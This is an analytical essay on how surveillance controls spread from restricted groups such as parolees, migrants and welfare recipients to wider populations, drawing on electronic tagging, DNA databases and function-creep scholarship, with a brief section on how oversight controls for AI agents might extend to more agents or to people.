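# How monitoring spreads from restricted groups to the general public, and what this implies for controls on AI agents

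## What it means for monitoring to spread

Monitoring spreads when a control that an authority or a company first used on one group comes to cover others. In the United States, for example, state laws require many drivers convicted of drink-driving to fit an ignition interlock, a device that keeps the car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. In 2021 Congress ordered the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to write a standard requiring every new passenger car to have technology that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. The standard would extend monitoring from convicted drivers to anyone who drives a new passenger car.

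The two devices are different. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), a campaign group that supports the law, stresses in its *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) that the new technology is neither a breathalyser nor an ignition interlock. It has to be "passive", which NHTSA, in its report *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), takes to mean that it works without any action by the people in the car. So the device in convicted drivers' cars is not about to be fitted to everyone else's, but its effect on the driver may spread, so that other cars also won't go when a sensor detects alcohol. This effect is probably better to track than the hardware, which manufacturers change all the time. But it needs to be described precisely, because a loose enough description makes almost any control seem to derive from any other.

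### The basic terms

Monitoring means watching behaviour as it happens, or soon after, to detect something and respond to it. The watcher can be a person, such as a lifeguard at a swimming pool, or a machine, such as bank software that checks card payments and flags unusual ones to staff.

A log is a stored record of what a person or a system did, such as an itemised phone bill. Whether keeping a log amounts to monitoring can depend on how often somebody inspects it. A shop's till roll that sits in a drawer for years is only a log, but a manager who reads it every evening to see which cashier is slow is monitoring the cashiers.

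An interlock blocks an action until some condition is met, and it does not have to keep a record. For example, a microwave oven will not run with its door open, and some payment systems hold a large transfer until a second employee approves it.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with limited supervision, using tools such as browsers, code or payment services. An agent asked to book a hotel, for example, searches websites, compares prices and pays for a room, whereas a chatbot asked about hotels only lists them. The deployer is the organisation that runs the agent, either for its own use or as a service to users.

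Normalisation is the process by which a control that once seemed exceptional comes to seem ordinary, as happened with the doorbell camera. *Privacy Nicks* (Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan, 2024) argues that people get used to being observed through many small intrusions of this sort, each too minor for the law to address. Normalisation is a change in attitudes, so it can happen without spread, which is a change in who is monitored, and spread can happen without it. For example, the public may come to see electronic tags on offenders as ordinary even if no one else ever wears one.

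### More people, more purposes, more detail

A control can grow by covering more people, serving more purposes or collecting more detail. Arguments about surveillance often fail to distinguish between these. In a hypothetical warehouse, a badge reader at the gate records when agency workers arrive and leave, and the payroll office uses the times to work out their wages.

Suppose the firm now gives badges to its permanent staff and pays them, too, by the times it records. The badge reader then covers more people, but its purpose and the kind of data it collects stay the same. If a manager instead starts using the agency workers' times to decide whose contract to renew, the monitoring gains a purpose but involves no new people or data. If the firm instead buys a reader that also photographs each agency worker's face, but still uses the records only for wages, the monitoring only becomes more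 detailed.

Only the badges for permanent staff count as spread in the strict sense. This is also the change that those affected are most likely to notice, because each of them has to collect a badge. The agency workers may never find out about the manager.

In practice, monitoring can spread in several ways at once. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, enforces its road charges with cameras that read number plates (1,544 of them, according to Tech Monitor). In 2014 Boris Johnson, then mayor, gave the Metropolitan Police limited access to the text data from these cameras. This added a new purpose but changed little else, since the same cameras still recorded the same cars. In 2022 his successor, Sadiq Khan, gave the police both more detail and data on more people in a single decision. He added images, which campaigners who challenged the decision said could show a vehicle's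 colour and make, its driver and perhaps people on the pavement. He also extended police access from the congestion charging zone to the whole of inner London, the Romford Recorder reported.

Growth in purposes is usually called function creep, the expansion of a system beyond its original purpose. Bert-Jaap Koops, a scholar of law and technology, observed in *The concept of function creep* (2021) that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase to criticise technologies, but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. Koops noted that authors either left it undefined or defined it in a few words, assuming readers would know what they meant.

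His own definition is "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". "Transformative" means that the system ends up doing a different kind of thing, which separates creep from ordinary improvement. "Imperceptibly" means that each step passes for a slight extension of the last. "Contestable" means that the change deserves a debate, which people may never have had because there was no obvious moment of decision. By this test, the manager who uses payroll times to choose whom to keep is a case of function creep, because a wage record has become a tool for hiring and firing. A payroll clerk who uses the same times to work out holiday pay is hardly a case of it, because the record is still being used to calculate pay.

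A critic writing for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, objects that the word "creep" makes something normal look exceptional. The critic argues that the capacity to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, and that repurposing is a risk wherever somebody holds data. That seems right as a forecast about stored data. It weakens Koops's definition less than the critic supposes, since a change can be predictable in general and still go unnoticed by the people it affects. But if new uses are the rule, whoever sets up a log should state in advance which uses are prohibited.

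### Two versions of the claim

Two well-known statements of the idea that controls start with the powerless and spread to everyone come from writers who want people to resist that spread.

*Want to Predict the Future of Surveillance?* (The American Prospect, 2014), by Virginia Eubanks, who studies technology and poverty, starts with a conversation she had about ten years earlier with a young mother on welfare, whom she calls Dorothy. Dorothy liked her electronic benefit card, except that her caseworker routinely looked through the purchases she made with it. She told Eubanks that poor women were the test subjects and everyone else was next.

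Eubanks generalised this into the idea of "low rights environments", settings where people expect little political accountability or transparency. Her examples include poor communities, repressive social programmes, dictatorships, and military and intelligence operations. In such settings, a right to refuse can be useless in practice. She pointed out that applicants for public assistance in the United States could decline to sign the form that lets agencies share their personal data. But then they could not get food stamps, childcare or emergency housing, or even talk to a caseworker about what else was available.

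In her essay, she wrote that the most sweeping digital surveillance technologies are designed and tested in low-rights environments, and that whatever passes its tests there will "eventually be used on everyone". The first claim is easier to check, because every sweeping system that began among people who were free to refuse it counts against it. The second can be tested only with a time limit, because "eventually" has no date. If a control stayed inside welfare offices for thirty years, for example, that should count against the claim.

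Her main example also may not show monitoring spreading from one group to another. Eubanks wrote a few months after Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency (NSA), and she treated middle-class shock at them as the moment when other Americans caught up with Dorothy. But a caseworker reading card purchases and an intelligence agency collecting phone records belong to different institutions and use different tools. The essay does not show how one led to the other, and they may have developed in parallel. Eubanks also described surveillance in the United States as "separate and unequal", with poor people and minorities under heavier direct scrutiny, such as police stop-and-frisk in New York. This counts against her forecast, because where that inequality lasts, the control has not reached everyone.

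Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, calls his version the "shitty technology adoption curve". He has restated it several times on his blog, Pluralistic, including in *Bossware and the shitty tech adoption curve* (February 2021), *The Shitty Tech Adoption Curve Has a Business Model* (2023) and *The future of Amazon coders is the present of Amazon warehouse workers* (March 2025). He adds an order and a mechanism to Eubanks's account, though the order has varied.

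| Stage | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | asylum seekers, prisoners, parolees | prisoners, migrants, children, mental patients, benefit recipients | prisoners, refugees, mental patients |
| Next | children, people on benefits, mental patients; then manual workers; then office workers | "bit by bit" upwards, no groups named | immigrants, manual workers, schoolchildren |
| Last | everybody, even first-class air passengers | the most socially powerful | everyone, the rich and powerful included |

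One version of the theory puts children first, and another puts them alongside manual workers. A theory that allowed every such order would rule out very little, so the claim worth testing is the broader one that monitoring reaches people with little power before people with a lot.

Vendors and employers cannot start by monitoring rich and powerful people, because those people get results when they complain. Starting with people whose complaints are ignored makes the technology familiar and shows the vendor which features provoke resistance, so that it can remove them before the technology reaches more powerful people. Doctorow's example is "bossware", software that employers use to watch their staff. Laundry workers had fought a system that they called the "electronic whip". InterGuard, a monitoring company, later sold a product that employers could install and run without workers' knowledge.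 In Pluralistic, Doctorow infers that the vendor had learned from the laundry workers' resistance, but a company has plenty of other reasons to sell covert software.

He calls the pattern a leading indicator, not a prophecy, but in 2025 he made a testable forecast. He wrote that the monitoring Amazon uses on its warehouse staff and drivers would reach its programmers, because only their scarcity had protected them and mass layoffs across the technology industry were ending it. Two outcomes would count against him. Programmers might become easy to replace and still escape warehouse-style monitoring, or the monitoring might reach them while they were still scarce. In the second case, the forecast would be correct, but his mechanism would not explain why.

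Organised resistance complicates the evidence for both writers. Doctorow urges better-off workers to fight a technology in solidarity while it is still aimed at somebody else. If they did and won, the control would stop spreading and his curve would look wrong, even if he was right about the pressure behind it. A control that stalled because people organised against it is therefore weaker evidence against him than one that nobody tried to extend.

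### Counting the controls that stayed put

Writers usually cite controls that did spread. Pluralistic, for example, cited closed-circuit cameras, facial recognition, location tracking and web surveillance, all of which are now commonplace. Such examples cannot show how often controls spread, because they leave out the controls that did not.

Examples of controls that spread from restricted groups to the general public don't show that starting with those groups makes spread more likely. Suppose that prisons, welfare offices and border agencies introduce 100 controls, and 10 of them later reach the general public. Suppose also that companies introduce 40 controls among customers who chose them, and 20 of those reach the general public. Someone looking at ordinary life will find 30 controls, 10 of which started in prisons, welfare offices or border agencies. An essay could present those 10 as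 true and alarming examples, but in this example a control that started with a restricted group had only a 1 in 10 chance of reaching the general public, compared with 1 in 2 for a control that started with willing customers.

Nothing suggests that the real figures look like that, but the stories would read the same if they did. A fair test has to include controls that never spread beyond the group they started with, and controls that reached everyone without starting in a restricted group. Controls that never spread are hard to find, because a tracking scheme that a prison drops after a year tends to leave a line in a budget but no written history.

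*Reassembling surveillance creep*, by Ask Risom Bøge and Peter Lauritsen, takes up the sociologist David Lyon's observation that people often understand surveillance creep deterministically, as if the technologies spread through society on their own and by their own logic. Anyone who believes this has no reason to look for cases where monitoring failed to spread, which makes those cases easy to leave out. The paper also points to other accounts, including one by Dahl and Sætnan in which creep happens because a system's users creatively find new uses for it. If people extend monitoring, somebody has to want the extension, pay for it and win the argument for it, and they can fail at any of these.

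Cases are also hard to classify while their outcome is undecided. The law on new cars set an original deadline of November 2024 for the final standard, but as of late October 2026 NHTSA had still not formally proposed one, according to Blaze Media's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026). A count made today could list the technology as a control on its way to every driver or as one that has stalled, and either classification might prove wrong in five years.

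### Two questions about AI agents

With AI agents the question of spread divides in two, because there are two populations that a control could come to cover.

Controls may spread from some agents to all agents. A deployer might first require human approval before an agent that pays invoices can send money, and later require approval for every agent it runs, including one that only tidies a calendar. The theories of Eubanks and Doctorow do not fit this case neatly. An agent has no vote, no union and no lawyer, so by their measure it ranks below any prisoner. But the deployer loses time and money whenever an agent has to stop and wait, and deployers are often large companies whose complaints get results. Normalisation also works differently, because if anyone gets used to the control and comes to expect it on every agent, it will be engineers, customers and regulators rather than the agents.

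Controls could also spread from agents to people, even if no one decides to monitor a person. If an agent answers email, a full log of its work will contain other people's messages. A log of human approvals shows who approved what, when, and how long they took to decide. Controls could spread more directly if an employer with a complete record of an agent's work starts to wonder why it has no such record for an employee doing the same job.

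Whether controls spread to more AI agents is a separate question from whether they monitor more people. Every agent could have an interlock that stores no data about anyone, while a single closely logged agent in one office could record everyone who writes to it.

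## How a control starts with people who cannot refuse: electronic tagging

Electronic tagging uses a device fixed to a person's body, usually at the ankle, to check where they are. Courts and immigration agencies now impose tags on people awaiting trial, on probation or parole, or facing deportation. But participants in the first experiments could reject the equipment if they disliked it. In the 1960s Ralph Schwitzgebel, a graduate student at Harvard, and William Hurd, an electrical engineer, built a tracking system and tried it on parolees, psychiatric patients and student volunteers, among others. The wearer carried more than two kilograms of radio and battery, and relay stations picked up the signal every 30 seconds across about five city blocks.

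Schwitzgebel reported results for sixteen participants, who ranged from an offender with more than 100 arrests to a young business person with none. They either got used to the system within a few days or rejected it as too intrusive and embarrassing. The idea later received little attention for about a decade.

A court can offer a defendant an ankle tag as an alternative to jail. A parole board can require one for early release, and an immigration agency can require one for release from detention, where US agencies also take migrants' DNA. Welfare offices do something similar with benefits, as in Eubanks's example of applicants who had to share their data to get food stamps. In all these settings, the authority controls something the person badly needs, so it can more easily introduce a device that is still heavy, unreliable or humiliating than a company could sell one to customers free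 to return it.

### Three men on curfew in Albuquerque

Jack Love, a state judge in Albuquerque, New Mexico, revived the idea after seeing a 1977 Spider-Man newspaper strip in which the villain locks a tracking bracelet onto the hero. According to Reason (2012), a libertarian magazine, Love thought such a device could ease jail crowding and let minor offenders serve their sentences in a way "less degrading than being confined in prison". Several electronics companies turned him down, but Michael Goss, a salesman at one of them, Honeywell, left to start his own business and build the device.

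Love showed reporters the transmitter on his own ankle in March 1983. The New Mexico Supreme Court reluctantly allowed a trial of the device, and in April Love ordered a man to wear one, followed soon after by two more people, Criminal Legal News reported. These appear to be the first tags that any court ordered.

The transmitter was about the size of a cigarette packet and had a range of roughly 100 metres. Houk (1984) explained in *Electronic Monitoring of Probationers* that a receiver in the wearer's home detected whether the signal was there. The receiver reported this by telephone line to a county computer. The men had a curfew from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m., so the county could tell whether each man was at home overnight, but not where he went during the day or what he did indoors. One man kept his curfew and still turned up drunk. The first wearer was a heroin user, and his criminal associates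 started avoiding him because they feared the tag could transmit their conversations.

The tag had no such function, but some later equipment comes close. *People on Electronic Monitoring* (Zhang, Kang-Brown and Kotler, 2024) describes home-detention devices with two-way communication, which supervising officers could potentially use to listen in on a household. The paper comes from the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and campaign group that wants fewer people in custody.

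### From presence to movement to faces

Companies began selling tags with satellite positioning (GPS) in 1998. A radio tag can show that someone has left home, but a GPS tag can also show where they went, such as a clinic, a church or a lawyer's office. Zhang and colleagues report that between 2005 and 2015 the number of GPS devices in the US criminal justice system rose from 2,897 to 88,172, while the number of radio devices fell by a quarter to 37,706.

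Phone apps came next. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports migrants, monitors people outside detention through its Alternatives to Detention programme. Many of them use the SmartLINK app, which combines face recognition, voice identification and GPS to confirm their location during check-ins, according to Documented, a New York immigration news outlet.

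| Method | What it records | How often | Who receives the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio tag | whether the wearer is near a receiver at home | throughout curfew hours | monitoring staff, who report absences to the court or probation office |
| GPS tag | the wearer's movements | continuously, while the battery lasts | the supplier or the agency, depending on who runs the scheme |
| Phone app | face, voice and location | at check-ins | the supervising agency, usually through a supplier |

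SmartLINK therefore collects less about people's movements than a GPS tag does, but it also collects data on their faces and voices. An app is also much easier to extend to more people, because nobody has to fit a device. Virginia's Department of Corrections used an app called ShadowTrack for the people it considered the lowest risk. Users confirmed their identity by face and voice and answered questions on topics such as recent drug use, and the app sent the results to staff. It covered two people on a single day in 2018, but by 2020 the daily figure was nearly 5,000. GPS tagging in the state grew only from about 500 people to 700 between 2015 and 2020.

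The jump came partly from the pandemic, when the department wanted to avoid face-to-face meetings. These people were already under supervision, so the app may have replaced appointments more than it reduced their freedom. But automation makes stricter rules practical. Zhang and colleagues cite research on an app that required five random breath tests a day, which no probation office could carry out in person.

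### Agreeing under threat

Whether someone accepts a tag depends heavily on what will happen if he refuses. Talking Points Memo's *What It's Really Like to Live With an ICE-Issued Ankle Monitor* describes a man it calls Miguel, who went to a routine ICE appointment in New York and was jailed for two months. He then won release on bond, money he would lose if he failed to return to court. Before he could leave, agents put a monitor on his ankle. Miguel said he accepted it because his other choices were jail or deportation. He wore it for ten months and bought baggy trousers to hide it from his co-workers.

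Some people have even less choice. A man named Diallo, who speaks no English, told Documented (2025) that officers had tagged him at an appointment without any explanation, and he could not say why he was under surveillance.

A spokesman for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE, told Scripps News that anyone worried about wearing a monitor should accept $3,000 and a free flight home (*The big and growing business of ICE ankle monitors*, 2026). A person can therefore refuse the tag by giving up their case for staying in the country.

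ICE can also get more people to agree to a tag without changing the tag. Truthout's *Trump Administration Is Hiking Immigration Bond Costs to Keep Migrants Locked Up* reports that immigration judges refused about 60% of bond requests in the first year of Trump's second term, up from about 53% in the last year of Biden's. Envision Freedom Fund, a charity that pays bonds in New York and New Jersey, told the outlet that the average bond in the requests it received rose from $6,200 in 2024 to $14,200 in 2026. As detention gets harder to leave, a tag becomes more attractive by comparison, so high acceptance is poor evidence that people find tags tolerable.

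Tagging could still be a fair bargain. Someone who would otherwise be detained gains a great deal from a tag, even if he dislikes it, and would be worse off without the offer. But the bargain is fair only if he really faced detention and the authority did not threaten it just to make him agree.

### A weaker claim to privacy

People under supervision also have less legal protection. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, and courts often start by asking whether a person had a "reasonable expectation of privacy", which is limited for parolees. In *Samson v. California* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a police search of a parolee the officer did not suspect of anything, partly because he had signed an agreement allowing such searches as a condition of leaving prison on parole.

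*No Privacy in Public = No Privacy for the Precarious* (Skinner-Thompson, 2020) describes a broader version of this loop. American courts tend to treat privacy as secrecy, so they give little protection to information that others have already seen. One federal appeals court allowed police to film the outside of a man's home without a warrant for ten weeks, using a camera on a utility pole. The rule applies to everyone, but affluent people can build higher walls, while homeless people have to live where others can see them. People whom the authorities already watch therefore have less information that the law will protect.

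Judges have set some limits. In a 2015 case from North Carolina, the Supreme Court held that attaching a tracker to a person's body is a search, but left open whether that search was reasonable. Three years later, in *Carpenter v. United States*, it restricted police access to records of where a mobile phone had been. Skinner-Thompson considers that decision important but modest, because the Court stressed that it was narrow.

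Data protection law gave a British regulator another way to challenge tagging. In June 2022 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, began a pilot that put GPS tags on up to 600 migrants on immigration bail. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, ruled against the pilot in March 2024. It found that the Home Office had not shown that continuous tracking was necessary, considered how it would affect vulnerable people, or properly assessed how intrusive it was. It also criticised the information given to the people wearing the tags.

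The regulator asked whether the Home Office could justify collecting the data. This put the burden on the Home Office, and the regulator did not have to ask how much privacy a migrant on bail could expect. But the ruling came after the pilot had ended, and it did not ban the tagging of migrants. It ordered the Home Office to change how it handled the data it still held, and warned that any future tracking on the same basis would break the law.

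In the United States, the people affected may not be able to read the full rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE moves to shackle some 180,000 immigrants with GPS ankle monitors* (2025) reported that ICE told staff in a June 2025 memo to put ankle monitors on everyone in its monitoring programme "whenever possible". ICE published the memo with parts blacked out, and in November 2026 two immigrant groups were still in court asking it to publish the full version on its website, according to WHQR's *Immigrant rights groups in Charlotte federal court press ICE to publish ankle* (2026). Government lawyers argued that the case was moot because a full copy had been released by mistake in another lawsuit.

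### Who pays and what improves

Goss's company ran out of money within months of the first court order. It survived because of Boulder Industries, a Colorado firm that made radio tags for identifying dairy cows and needed a new market. The firm's president, David Hunter, asked an assistant to assess electronic monitoring. The assistant reported that probation departments thought it was too new, too much work and a threat to their jobs. Hunter saw this as an opportunity and lent Goss's company $250,000.

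Boulder Industries became BI Incorporated, which bought smaller competitors and now belongs to GEO Group, the largest private operator of ICE detention centres. In September 2025 BI won an ICE contract initially valued at $1.02 billion, and a year later the agency had committed $228.5 million of it, Scripps News reported. GEO's chief executive, George Zoley, told investors that the phone app was "far less expensive than the ankle monitors", so GEO takes in more money when ICE moves someone from the app to an ankle monitor.

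Sarah Decker, a lawyer at the Robert and Ethel Kennedy Human Rights Center, told Scripps News that this profit is the real reason for the policy. DHS denies this and says ankle monitors track people more accurately. The contract explains why GEO would welcome the change, but not why ICE, which pays for the monitoring, would make it.

DHS has also defended monitoring as the most cost-effective way to make people comply, even those with no criminal record and no known risk of absconding, according to *全美非公民戴電子腳鐐人數增至3倍 華人走線客吐心聲* in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. Monitoring may be more cost-effective than detention, but cost-effectiveness would favour ankle monitors over the app only if they improved compliance enough to cover their extra cost. Austin Kocher, who analyses immigration data, sees no sign that better compliance is driving the change and attributes it to a preference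 for more punitive surveillance.

Sometimes the wearer pays instead, and an authority can expand a control more easily when somebody else pays for it. In 1987 a Los Angeles judge considered tagging a woman in a halfway house, for which she would have paid $10 a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Incarceration by Computer Gadget*. Lawsuits have since accused some local companies of charging more than $900 a month. Officials in several places told Zhang and colleagues that they designed their schemes to run mainly on these fees. By contrast, several small and midsized counties stopped tagging because of its problems, and officials there called it costly and burdensome to run.

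Tags have improved with use, but mainly in ways that matter to the agencies that buy them. They are far lighter than Schwitzgebel's equipment and record far more, but their wearers still report basic faults. The battery in Miguel's tag lasted four hours. In a 2021 survey of nearly 150 people whom ICE had tagged, 90% reported pain or discomfort and one in five reported electric shocks. A 2021 analysis of the sheriff's programme in Chicago found that more than 80% of alerts were false, which is a problem for staff as well as wearers.

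This only partly fits Doctorow's account, in which suppliers learn from the first users which features provoke resistance and then remove them. SmartLINK removed the most visible feature, the device on the ankle. But ICE then began moving people back to ankle monitors, even though SmartLINK was available, cheaper and less conspicuous.

### How many people wear tags

American agencies don't have to report a national total, so Zhang and colleagues collected figures from all 50 states, more than 500 counties and several federal agencies. They estimated that 254,700 adults were under electronic monitoring in 2021, 150,700 of them in the criminal justice system and 103,900 under ICE. The number monitored by ICE rose to 360,000 in 2022, which probably brought the total to nearly half a million.

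That total is now out of date. TRAC's *Immigration Detention Quick Facts* (2026), from a data centre that publishes government immigration records, reports that 183,181 people were in ICE's monitoring programmes on 11 July 2026. If the criminal justice figure had stayed at its 2021 level, the national total would be about 334,000, but that combines counts taken five years apart. In England and Wales, which are much smaller, roughly 20,000 people were wearing tags in 2024, according to Ministry of Justice statistics.

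The total number of people ICE monitors hides a large change in how it monitors them. TRAC (2024) found that ICE had nearly 300,000 people on SmartLINK in December 2022 and just under 160,000 by March 2024. The number on ankle monitors rose from about 4,000 in June 2023 to 17,796 in March 2024 and nearly 54,000 by July 2026. Kocher reports in *Trump Administration Orders Massive Expansion of GPS Ankle Monitors for Immigrants* that overall enrolment has hardly moved since mid-2023. The July 2026 total is also close to that of a year earlier, and about three in ten people in the programme now wear an ankle monitor. Most of the recent growth in ankle monitoring is therefore more detailed monitoring of a population of roughly constant size, rather than spread to more people.

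### What a tag replaces

Supporters present tagging as an alternative to custody, and the best evidence for it comes from comparisons with prison. In *Criminal Recidivism after Prison and Electronic Monitoring* (2013), Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky studied Argentina, where detainees were assigned to judges at random and some judges used tags far more than others. About 13% of those released from tagging were later rearrested, compared with about 22% of those released from prison. Because the assignment was random, tagging itself likely caused much of the gap. This shows that tagging does less harm than prison, but it doesn't show whether tagging benefits people who would otherwise have gone home without a tag.

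Roman Rivera's *Release, Detain, or Surveil?* compares tagging with both jail and ordinary release for defendants awaiting trial in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Compared with jail, tagging led to more minor misconduct before trial, but to better case outcomes for defendants and lower costs from later reoffending. Compared with ordinary release, it reduced missed court dates and low-level offences, but added new cases against people who had broken the conditions of their release. Rivera concluded that tagging is probably an adequate substitute for jail. He was not convinced that it prevents enough serious crime to justify tagging people whom a judge would otherwise release.

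His result on missed court dates is more favourable than those in the wider literature. Zhang and colleagues report that several of the more rigorous evaluations found no significant improvement in court attendance or in the share of people who avoided a new arrest.

Critics reply that authorities often tag people who would otherwise be free. ICE's own figures support this for 2022, when it was monitoring more than 340,000 people but had never detained much more than 55,000 at once. It could not have locked up most of the people it monitored. The Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, objects instead that ICE used the programme to release people whom federal law required it to detain. Both criticisms can be true, since a law may require an agency to detain more people than it has beds for.

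By 2026 the case for calling these tags an alternative to detention was even weaker. ICE has held more people than its 2019 record on nearly every day since mid-June 2025, according to the Vera Institute of Justice's *Ten Things We Know from the Latest ICE Detention Data* (2026), so detention and ankle monitoring grew together. Detention might have grown even faster without the tags, though, so this evidence is not conclusive.

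People released on bond are a better test, because they are due to go free once a judge has set the bond and somebody has paid it. A tag added at that point does not replace detention. Talking Points Memo reported an estimate by Rosa Santana, who helps to run the charity Envision, that 98% of the people whose bonds it pays now get an ankle monitor on release or within days. This is one charity's estimate, but bond funds elsewhere describe the same change. One network has seen ICE put GPS monitors on people who had already won asylum.

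The number of people in custody can also fall without more tagging. Between mid-2019 and mid-2020, the jail population in Multnomah County, Oregon, fell by 37% while the number of people on electronic monitors fell from 106 to 47. Elsewhere, judges under pressure to keep jails empty during the pandemic used tags in place of jail sentences. Whether tagging replaces jail therefore depends on the place and period, and a national total cannot show whether this is happening.

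The most useful data would show what each judge or officer would have done if no tag had been available. Courts could ask for this before approving a tag, although a judge who wanted to use one might exaggerate how severe the alternative would have been. Researchers can avoid relying on the judge's word by comparing similar people who came before different judges, as Di Tella and Schargrodsky did. Agencies would also need to publish how many people return to custody for breaking the tag's rules, for example by letting the battery run down, because a tag may only delay jail. Most American programmes do not publish even basic statistics, according to Truthout, and few have ever produced an evaluation.

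## How the covered group is enlarged: DNA databases

A legislature can add thousands of people to a police DNA database by changing the list of qualifying offences, whereas a probation office needs another device and somebody to fit it for each additional person it tags.

Police usually take DNA by swabbing the inside of a person's cheek. A laboratory uses the sample to produce a profile, a string of numbers that describes a few points on the DNA. A computer compares the profile with others from blood, semen or saliva found at crime scenes. In *Was this an ending?*, Skinner and Wienroth describe this as continual surveillance, because police can search everyone in the database again whenever a new trace comes in.

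### From sex offenders to immigration detainees

In 1989 Virginia began collecting DNA from people convicted of sexual offences and certain violent crimes. A year later it extended the rule to everyone convicted of a felony, a crime that normally carries more than a year in prison. Other states followed at different times, and Congress widened federal collection in several steps.

| Year | Legal change | Effect |
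|---|---|---|
| 1994 | DNA Identification Act | let the FBI set up a national index of profiles |
| 2000 | DNA Analysis Backlog Elimination Act | required samples from people convicted of listed federal crimes, most of them violent or sexual |
| 2001 | Patriot Act | added terrorism offences and all other crimes of violence |
| 2004 | Justice for All Act | added all federal felonies |
| 2006 | DNA Fingerprint Act | allowed collection from people under federal arrest and from detained foreigners without permanent residence |
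| 2009 | Justice Department rule | told federal agencies to collect from both groups, with exceptions for some immigration detainees |
| 2020 | Amended Justice Department rule | ended the homeland security secretary's power to exempt detainees when resources were short |

The national index held fewer than half a million profiles at the end of 2000 and more than 20 million by 2021. These totals include crime-scene traces, and most of the profiles come from the states.

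Congress authorised sampling of both arrested people and migrants in the same sentence of the 2006 Act, although the table seems to show federal agencies getting used to sampling the first group before moving on to the second. A shortage of money and staff held back collection from migrants, and for about ten years DHS used its power of exemption to skip most of the people it detained without criminal charges. When the Justice Department withdrew that power, many more people had to give samples, without a new vote in Congress.

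In November 2025 DHS proposed extending collection well beyond people in custody, to anyone of any age who files an immigration application or is associated with one, unless DHS exempts them. They would have to provide biometrics, which are bodily data that can identify a person. Bloomberg Government's *US Plan Requires Biometrics From All Immigration Benefit Seekers* (2025) reports that DHS currently requires biometrics only for certain purposes, including asylum, work permits, permanent residence and naturalisation. The proposal's wording, quoted by the immigration law firm BAL in *DHS issues proposed rule to amend biometrics use and collection by USCIS* (2025), covers sponsors and explicitly includes US citizens, so an American who sponsors a foreign husband could have to provide biometrics.

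DHS could ask for a face image or a voice print instead of a DNA sample, and it describes DNA mainly as a way to prove a family relationship or a person's sex. But the proposal would also provide for "continuous vetting" of immigrants throughout their stay, the National Law Review reports, so a single application could lead to years of checks.

The public could comment on the proposed rule until 2 January 2026. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS proposes rule to expand collection and use of biometrics by USCIS* (2025) lists it as proposed, and DHS does not appear to have issued a final version. DHS made a similar proposal in September 2020. A separate border rule took effect on 26 December 2025. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP issues rule to collect facial images and biometric information of noncitizens*, it lets officers require DNA and other biometrics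 from many non-citizens, while US citizens can decline even to be photographed for facial matching.

### How Danish police brought in burglars

Denmark opened its database in 2000 for people charged with a short list of serious crimes, including murder, sexual assault, battery and arson. Six months later it held the profiles of about 400 people, and its first hits involved burglars, whom the police were not allowed to register.

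Bøge and Lauritsen trace this to the island of Bornholm, where police were struggling with a wave of burglaries. A new laboratory technique could produce a DNA profile from the saliva on a cigarette end or a drinks bottle, and burglars often left these behind. The law stopped the police from registering a known burglar but let them store unidentified traces from any crime scene, so they stored the burglars' traces. When they charged a suspect, they took a blood sample and compared it with the database without adding it.

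One suspect matched four traces and eventually faced 44 counts of burglary and theft. Most other police districts then copied the method. In Copenhagen, police collected bottles and cigarette ends during raids on hash markets, hoping to link dealers to the stalls they had abandoned. By 2004 the database held far more unidentified profiles from burglaries than all other profiles combined.

In 2005 the Danish parliament allowed the police to add people charged with burglary, drug dealing and most other crimes that carry a prison sentence to the DNA database. The police had found a new purpose for the database several years earlier. By 2017 it held profiles of more than 110,000 people.

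Extending searches abroad was much harder. A European agreement was supposed to let police forces search one another's DNA databases by August 2011, but some countries had no database, others tested different points on the DNA, and much of the software was incompatible. Denmark was still not fully connected in 2017.

### Norway's "DNA reform"

According to Sundar's *DNA-register til bruk i straffesaker*, Norway's DNA register covered people convicted of homicide, rape, serious violence or drug crimes when it was set up in 1998. In 2004 the government appointed a committee to consider, among other things, whether police should be able to take DNA as freely as fingerprints. The committee's report, *Lov om DNA-register til bruk i strafferettspleien* (2005), was published in NOU, a series of official Norwegian inquiries. A 2008 reform extended collection to suspects in less serious crimes such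 as theft and burglary.

*It all happened so slowly* (Dahl and Sætnan, 2009) takes this expansion as its main case and uses England and Wales as a sign of where other databases may be heading. As Bøge and Lauritsen summarise it, Dahl and Sætnan point to creative users, technology that people can interpret in different ways, and shifts in the "moral terrain" once a system is in place. For example, debate may shift from whether the police should keep anyone's DNA to whose DNA they should keep.

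Bornholm is a good example of creative users. It is weaker evidence about moral terrain, because the local police changed their methods within months of the database opening, before the public had much time to get used to it. Dahl and Sætnan also ask which safeguards could make function creep governable, a more modest aim than preventing it.

One safeguard in Norway was a set of guidelines from the Director of Public Prosecutions, who could enlarge the covered group by changing them, without a new statute. The 2008 guidelines required registration of everyone given an unsuspended prison sentence of more than 60 days. The 2013 guidelines set a somewhat lower threshold, according to a decision quoted in the Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2019-1226-A* (2019).

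### The arguments for adding one more group

Once a DNA database exists, people who want to extend it no longer have to justify building it. They can say that the laboratories and software are already there and that adding one more profile costs little. In *The Status and Meaning of Criminal Procedure*, Aarli (2013) writes that DNA registers provide investigators with suspects "almost free of cost".

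Collecting DNA samples costs money, though searching them may be almost free. Funding for Norway's reform rose from 66 million kroner in 2008 to 117 million in 2010, and Aarli notes that the police still lacked the resources to take all the samples the law allowed. DHS's long exemption in the United States also suggests that adding people can be expensive.

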